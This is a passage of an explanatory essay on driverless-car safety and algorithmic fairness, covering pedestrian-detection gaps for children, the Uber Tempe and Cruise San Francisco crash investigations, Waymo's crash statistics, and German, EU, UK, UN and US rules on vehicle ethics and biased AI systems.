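The calculation assumes that each picture is independent of the last, which is unlikely. A child standing in shadow in one picture will usually still be in shadow a tenth of a second later. If half the misses in each group come from conditions that persist, the car will keep missing at least 2.5% of the first group and 5% of the second until those conditions change. The real figure probably lies between these two cases, but tests on separate photographs cannot measure it.

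Other sensors should help more, because they fail for different reasons. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness should affect it much less than it affects a camera. If lidar independently missed 1% of each group, the car would miss 0.05% of the first group and 0.1% of the second. The second group would still face twice the risk, but the difference would be 1 person in 2,000 instead of 1 in 20. Lidar might help children less, since a small body reflects fewer pulses.

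A sensor reading is also not enough. The test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had detected her but had not identified her as a pedestrian. Wilson et al. and Li et al. tested research software on camera images, not a commercial car with its full set of sensors. A more informative test would drive the complete car toward moving dummies of adults and children, by day and at night, and record how far away it began to brake for each.

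## Crash investigations and road safety records

A crash on a public road tests the whole car, including its sensors, predictions, planner and brakes. Investigators can compare what the car recorded with what happened and see whether it had to choose between victims.

### A pedestrian with changing labels

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, obtained the car's data and published the sequence of events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

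| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
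| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted where an object would go partly from where it had been, but it discarded the earlier positions whenever it changed the object's label. A single position gives no speed or direction, so after each change the software treated the woman as stationary. When a label lasted a little longer, the software assumed that she would travel along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. Until the last second or so, it did not predict that she would walk in front of the car.

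Even with the correct label, the software might not have predicted the crossing. It did not assume that pedestrians away from a crosswalk might want to cross, and could predict that they would only from their movements and only if it had continuously labeled them as pedestrians. Yet Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators reported that people occasionally crossed there.

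When the software finally detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, stopping in time would have required braking harder than its limit of 7 meters per second squared. In such cases it delayed braking for one second to rule out a false alarm and let the operator take over, but it did not alert her. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the system sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

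The earlier errors mattered more than the missing second of braking. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit, braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 miles an hour. But 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was still 74 meters away. By the stopping-distance formula, it could have stopped in time by slowing at 2.7 meters per second squared, about a third as hard as in an emergency stop.

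The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about a second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety management, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

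It also warned that people are very bad at watching for failures in a system that rarely fails. Uber had nevertheless reduced the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely checked the videos of operators at work. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo ran 20 simulations that assumed ideal sensors, and its braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

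The investigation report mentions no one whom the car would have endangered by braking for the woman, and the car's software did not rank her life below anyone else's. The designers' important choices were where to expect people to cross and how many false alarms to tolerate. These choices put people who crossed outside crosswalks at greater risk from the car than people who used them. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It also phased out the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

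### A frontal collision recorded as a side impact

On October 2, 2023, a woman in San Francisco crossed against the signal in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. She made it across the taxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 miles an hour and threw her in front of the taxi, which hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, the taxi started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

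Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to Exponent, the software chose its response to a collision partly by where on the car the impact occurred. Just before this impact, the relevant lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the car's side. The car therefore began to pull over instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

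The car did not need to pull over because it was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the edge of the lane. It made its final stop only after her body interfered with a wheel enough for the software to detect a fault. Exponent found that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

Pulling out of traffic is often sensible after a collision. The designers had made this maneuver depend on the car correctly locating the person it had hit, but had given it no reliable way to detect someone underneath. Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and said that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary.

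Exponent also concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting her in the first place. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, disagrees, using figures from Exponent's own report. The woman entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, when she was about 6.6 meters ahead. At 18.4 miles an hour, a car braking at 8 meters per second squared needs about 4.2 meters to stop. That left the car about 0.3 seconds to react, but it took more than half a second just to send the command to brake.

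Few human drivers could have reacted in 0.3 seconds, so Exponent may be right that a reasonable person would have hit her too. But companies often promote driverless cars for their fast reactions, so an ordinary human driver is a low standard here.

Koopman also criticizes what the car did earlier. While the woman was crossing its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour because a learned prediction program forecast that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks. The software had also predicted paths on which the woman and the Nissan could collide, but did not account for that possibility. Even after they collided, the car kept its speed and then sped up slightly.

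Slowing down earlier or staying still after the impact would not have required a choice between victims. The accounts mention nobody whom either action would have put in danger.

### Collisions that reach a stationary car

In some serious crashes of 2026, the driverless car had even less to decide. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report to the federal regulator about a crash in Miami Beach in July. The Waymo was moving slowly, yielding to a pedestrian, and stopped when another car pulled out ahead. The other car then began a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle flew into the front of the stationary Waymo. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries.

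In Phoenix in November, an oncoming car hit a Waymo stopped at an intersection and pushed it into a second Waymo, sending three people to hospital, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. A crash in Dallas in August began more like the one in San Francisco. Police said a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

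These are early accounts from the company, the police and local news, so later investigations may change the details. But the Waymo cars in Miami Beach and Phoenix were stopped at impact, and nothing suggests that their software was choosing a victim.

### Comparing 271 million miles with human driving

Individual crashes show how a system failed, but not how often. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas, about 180 instead of 1,020. It also reports 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death.

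The crash rate for human drivers comes from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crowded districts usually have more crashes.

They also count the vehicles involved in crashes, not the crashes themselves. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A Waymo that hits somebody after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but counting crashes would make it look twice as dangerous.

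The most debatable step is the adjustment for crashes that people never report. Waymo has to report even minor contact to the regulator, while US officials estimate that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers never reach the police. Waymo therefore raises its estimate of the human injury rate by almost half. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo does not adjust the figure for serious injuries in this way.

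The comparison includes drunk and distracted drivers, which is reasonable for estimating the effect of replacing ordinary traffic with Waymo's cars, but a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a tougher comparison. In a study of insurance claims by Swiss Re and Waymo, the cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent-model vehicles over 25 million miles. This partly accounts for the advantage of newer cars, but not for driver attention. The crash comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, and a Waymo traveling empty has nobody inside to injure. However, there were also 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and airbags deploy whether or not the Waymo has passengers.

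Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a reliable comparison. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say that its cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller reduction in crashes. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to police than human drivers did, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers, so an overall average can hide poor performance in one city. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin by June 2026. The two Austin results can both be true because the institute studied an earlier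 period and included crashes without injuries.

### Who is still getting hurt

An average can also hide a transfer of risk from one group of road users to another, as in the statistical trolley problem. Waymo's breakdown by crash type makes it possible to look for such a transfer.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
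| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo does not seem to have protected passengers at the expense of people outside the car. Crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists make up about 20% of the injury crashes expected with human drivers, but only 13% of Waymo's. The reduction in injury crashes appears slightly smaller for cyclists than for pedestrians, but the counts are too small to be sure. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be about 85% to 97% for pedestrians and 74% to 94% for cyclists.

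Some of the remaining risk to cyclists has little to do with how the car plans its path. In March 2026, a passenger in a Waymo stopped at a red light in San Francisco opened a rear door into a bicycle lane, and a cyclist rode into the door (Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*).

Rear-end crashes fell least and now account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The table does not show which vehicle was in front, but other records suggest that the self-driving car often is. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents before the death in Tempe, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. In a recent crash, a Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian, and police cited the driver behind it for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*).

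A car that brakes readily for pedestrians could move some risk to the people behind it. Even so, rear-end crashes fell by almost half compared with human drivers.

Tests of pedestrian detection found that research software missed children much more often than adults, but the table does not show whether Waymo's cars benefit children as much as adults. Waymo does not separate the two groups, and seven pedestrian crashes are too few for a breakdown to show much. Children could be benefiting much less than adults without noticeably changing the 93%.

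### Looking for dilemmas in the records

None of the crashes described here was a documented forced choice between victims. This suggests that such choices are rare, but it only loosely limits how common they could be.

If a review of all of Waymo's 271 million miles found no forced choices, it would rule out rates much higher than one in 90 million miles, but not lower ones. At that rate, if forced choices happened at random, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the same rate would mean about 35,000 forced choices a year. At Schwartz's hypothetical rate of one in 12 billion miles, the expected number in Waymo's whole record would be only 0.02, too few to distinguish that rate from zero.

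Nobody has publicly examined those miles in this way, and crash records are a poor substitute because they leave out dangerous situations that ended without a crash. For example, according to the NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the federal vehicle safety regulator's investigation of Cruise, the company identified 1,113 reports involving a conflict with a pedestrian, and only five of these ended in a collision. A car that had to steer between two people and narrowly missed both would normally appear only in its company's files.

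Regulators depend on companies to explain those files. By the morning after the San Francisco crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that staff played, or tried to play, the full video in meetings with regulators that day but did not mention the dragging. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. The firm did not find that Cruise had deliberately misled regulators. California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later, saying that it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

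Even complete files might not reveal a trade-off made by a learned planner, because the planner may record only what the sensors detected and how the car steered. If the car moved away from a truck and hit a cyclist, its log would show the movement but might not show whether the truck caused it. To find out, an investigator would have to replay the scene in simulation with and without the truck.

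## What laws and official ethics codes require

Replaying a crash in simulation might show why a car steered as it did, but an investigator would still need a rule to judge the result. Germany produced one of the first official sets of such rules. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a 14-member commission, chaired by a former constitutional judge. Its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The transport ministry (BMVI) published the commission's 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017).

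### The German rules on unavoidable accidents

The commission first asks manufacturers to prevent dilemmas, for example by making cars drive defensively and keeping them to roads they can handle. If an accident is unavoidable, the car must put human life before animals and property. The commission admits that this rule could cause harm, since hitting "property" might mean spilling a tanker's oil or cutting off a city's electricity. It adopted the rule anyway because cars could follow it with existing technology.

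Rule 9 covers choices between people and has four parts:

- Cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

The second and third parts seem to conflict, because a car that reduces the number of injuries will sometimes hit one person instead of several. The commission begins its explanation with a 2006 ruling on Germany's Aviation Security Act, in which the Constitutional Court refused to let the state sacrifice innocent people to save others. But when programmers write a car's software, nobody knows who the victims will be. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in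 everyone's interest before they know whom it will harm. For example, if a rule for unavoidable collisions lowered every road user's yearly risk of death from 30 in a million to 28 in a million, everyone, including the people it would later kill, would have a reason to accept it in advance.

This argument works only if the software reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure", a condition that few real programs would meet exactly. Program B, one of the two imaginary programs in the statistical trolley problem, clearly fails because nearly all its benefit goes to passengers. Program A comes close, but it reduces the risk to passengers and cyclists by slightly different amounts, so it also fails if the condition is taken literally.

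The commission also refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. In Nyholm and Smids' case of the runaway truck, the car would have to stay in its lane, because the pedestrian on the sidewalk is not involved. The commission thought the answer might be different if several people were already in immediate danger and the only question was how many to save. For example, a car whose brakes have failed might be heading for two groups at once. The members could not agree on such cases and recommended further study.

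They also left open whether a car should put its occupants' lives ahead of other people's. In their example, a car on a hillside road can go over a cliff, killing its driver, or hit several children playing in the road. The report says that no one has a duty to sacrifice their own life for others, which favors the driver. It also says that people involved in traffic risks must not sacrifice those who aren't, which favors the children. The report doesn't decide between them, but it objects to a programmer making this choice for the driver. TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with the commission member Christoph Lütge, is headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". But programmers who tell the car to brake and stay in its lane have still decided what will happen to the children.

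### What the German law kept

In 2021 Germany passed a law allowing driverless vehicles to operate in approved areas. It requires each vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm, giving human life the highest priority. If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, the system must not weigh those lives by people's personal characteristics.

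The law made the least disputed parts of the code mandatory and left out the rest of rule 9. The table compares the law and the code with the preferences of Moral Machine users.

| Users' preference | Commission's rules (2017) | German law (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Required | Required |
| More lives over fewer | Perhaps as a general policy, but no offsetting of victims | No specific rule |
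| Young over old | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Women over men, fit over unfit | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Uninvolved people must not be sacrificed | No specific rule |
| People crossing legally | No specific rule | No specific rule |

It is therefore illegal for a German driverless car to act on one of the three strongest preferences, sparing the young. The legal status of another, sparing more people, is unclear. The ban on considering personal features fits better with what people said when Bigman and Gray let them choose equal treatment.

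The law does not address numbers, but the commission said a human driver who killed one person to save five would still be acting unlawfully. It added that a court might excuse the driver. Courts make such judgments afterwards, about a particular driver in a particular emergency, and the commission thought programmers could not turn them into general instructions. Under separate rules on compensation, the keeper of a vehicle is liable for the danger it creates even when not at fault, according to the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026).

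### Vehicle rules in the EU, Britain and the UN

The expert group that advised the European Commission in 2020 to use driverless cars to reduce inequalities in risk also thought that regulators might be unable to specify what a car should do in each unavoidable crash. It relied on a fair distribution of risk in general to settle such dilemmas. This is only advice, and it doesn't say how much inequality is too much.

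The EU's binding rules for approving driverless systems are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), still in force as amended, repeats the German ban on weighing people by personal characteristics. Its original version also prohibits a car from putting the lives of people inside it above the lives of those outside. The policy that von Hugo seemed to announce for Mercedes in 2016 would break that rule.

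The same regulation suggests a measurable target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average speed of 40 kilometers an hour, that is one death in 400 million kilometers, slightly less than the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. The target is only indicative, and it counts all deaths together, so Programs A and B would score the same.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles with two aims: authorized vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The second aim concerns road safety as a whole, so Program B could satisfy it unless the statement also addresses who benefits. The act contains no rule about dilemmas. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole act into operation in the second half of 2027.

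On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer must present a safety case, an organized argument with evidence that its system poses no unreasonable risk. It must also have an audited safety management system, monitor its cars on the road, and record safety data for regulators to inspect (UN News, 2026). Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* adds that the software cannot rely on changing itself as it drives.

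These summaries of the UN rules describe how to prove that a car is safe and don't mention choosing between victims. In March 2026, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That makes sense for cars that meet so many kinds of traffic, but it leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever reviews the safety case.

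### What the EU asks of training data

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, deals with bias mainly through Article 10. It applies to "high-risk" systems that learn from data, a category that according to the National Law Review includes systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. As activeMind.legal reproduces the text, the maker of such a system has to:

1. state its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent;
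2. assess whether it has enough suitable data;
3. examine the data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination;
4. take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases;
5. identify gaps in the data and how to address them.

The datasets must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

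The first duty could have exposed the problem with the American hospital software, because its makers would have had to write down that they were using cost as a measure of illness. The third duty applies especially to systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as when police patrols produce the records used to decide the next patrols.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative" data and doesn't specify which fairness criterion a system must meet. The maker of a score like COMPAS could examine its data, find that equal error rates and equal predictive value conflict, and still not know which one the law requires. An inspector can more easily check that the maker examined the data than whether its conclusion was right.

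These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but as of December 2026, no company has to comply with Article 10. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made it law in July 2026, citing late technical standards and the late creation of national authorities. The duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for hiring, credit and similar uses, and on August 2, 2028 for AI that is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

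Even after those dates, many existing systems will be exempt. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027, for example, can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The exemption is narrower for systems intended for public authorities, whose makers and users must comply by August 2030. An employer could therefore keep using a biased program as long as its design doesn't change significantly, although ordinary discrimination law would still apply.

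The 2026 changes also make it easier to check for bias. To compare how a system treats ethnic groups, a company needs to know who belongs to which group, but European privacy law restricts the use of such data. A new Article 4a lets companies use it to detect and correct bias when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They have to protect the data, keep it from third parties and delete it afterwards. The permission covers many systems outside the high-risk category, but the article explicitly does not require their makers to check for bias.

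Article 10 will not apply directly to driverless cars, because the AI Act leaves most requirements for vehicles and some other products to separate legislation. The European Union says only that those laws will include corresponding requirements "in due course". The act will directly require a company that trains software to rank job applicants to check whether its training examples are representative, but a company that trains software to detect children in the road will have no such duty until vehicle law adds it.

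### Neutral rules with unequal effects

American law has had a way to challenge unintended discrimination for more than 50 years. The power company Duke Power required a high school diploma for its better jobs in North Carolina, where 34% of white men but only 12% of Black men had one. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that this was illegal, whatever the company's intentions, because the company had not shown that the requirement had anything to do with doing the jobs well. Lawyers call this disparate impact: a rule that is neutral on its face burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. Congress wrote the principle into employment law in 1991, with three steps:

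1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

For the first step, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's, the gap is generally evidence of disparate impact. The managers at the invented hiring firm interviewed 30% of the men and 15% of the women, a ratio of 0.5. The model trained on their decisions accepted 40% of the men and none of the women, a ratio of 0. Both ratios are below the 0.8 threshold, and nobody has to prove what the managers were thinking or examine how the model works.

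The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, not error rates or predictive values, so a perfect predictor can fail it. If 50% of one group and 20% of another could do a job, a program that selected exactly those people would have a ratio of 0.4. The employer would then have to justify the program at the second step, which should be easy if the program is perfect. Because a disparity leads to a demand for an explanation, the law does not have to choose one statistical definition of fairness.

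The third step suits machine learning well because a company can often train several models and compare them. When researchers changed the label for the hospital's patients from total cost to chronic conditions, the share of Black patients among those ranked highest nearly doubled. An applicant in an employment case would look for a similar alternative.

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing such rules, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal money. But an executive order cannot repeal an act of Congress, so workers and applicants can still sue under the 1991 law. The order mainly removes the government's help, which matters because a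 rejected applicant rarely has the data to compare groups.

In the private lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday replied that it does not make its customers' hiring decisions. In July 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue, on the theory that a software company can be liable as an agent if employers delegate screening to it.

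In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the period at issue, so the group could be very large. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. But if software companies can be defendants, applicants can use one case to challenge a model that many employers share, instead of suing each employer separately.

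### Colorado's change of direction

Colorado passed a law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems. It would have required companies to take reasonable care with high-risk systems and to assess their impact every year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The state repealed the law in May 2026, before it took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops both duties and applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

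The new law instead gives rights to individuals. Companies must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them, such as one about a job, a loan or an apartment. If the result is unfavorable, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language. The person can then ask to correct factual errors and have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and may not simply defer to the system.

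These rights would help someone whose file contains another person's debts, but they are much weaker against bias. If the hiring firm's model rejected a capable woman, she could learn that it had used her work history and education, but not that it had also rejected every other capable woman. The law gives her no right to correct a score or prediction. It also exempts hospitals and health insurers from most of these duties, except when they act as employers, so it would do little about a program like the one that predicted cost.

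Colorado's discrimination law remains in force, and under the new act companies cannot use automation as an excuse for breaking it. Courts must divide fault between the software's developer and the company that used it. A contract cannot make one pay for the other's discrimination, unless the company used the software in a way the developer never intended.

Even this narrower law may not be enforceable in January. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged it, and in mid-2026 a court barred the state from enforcing it until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, according to LawFuel. xAI does not have to make that request until the state finishes writing detailed rules.

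Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor calculate selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and to publish a summary each year. The law doesn't limit how much the rates can differ between groups, so an employer can report a large gap and keep using the tool.

### Banning a reason and measuring an effect

Laws on bias have created duties that someone can check, such as calculating a ratio, justifying a disparity or documenting what a label is supposed to measure. Several of these duties are weak, are delayed or lack enough enforcers. For trolley-style dilemmas, lawmakers have mainly written prohibitions against weighing people by age or gender and, in the EU, against giving passengers priority. The measurable duties in vehicle law concern overall safety and barely address who is harmed.

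The German and EU bans concern how a car is designed to choose in an emergency, whereas disparate impact concerns a system's effect on a group, whether or not anyone intended it. Faster R-CNN, one of the research programs tested on street images, missed children about five times as often as adults. A car that relied on it could still comply with the ban on weighing people by age, because nothing in its software would assign a child less value.

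The same program would narrowly fail the four-fifths rule, because it detected 95% of adults and 74% of children, a ratio of 0.78. But that rule was written for hiring and is too lenient for road safety. If the program had detected 90% of children, the ratio would have been 0.95 and it would have passed comfortably, even though it would still have missed children twice as often as adults. A regulator would do better to compare the percentages of adults and children the program misses.
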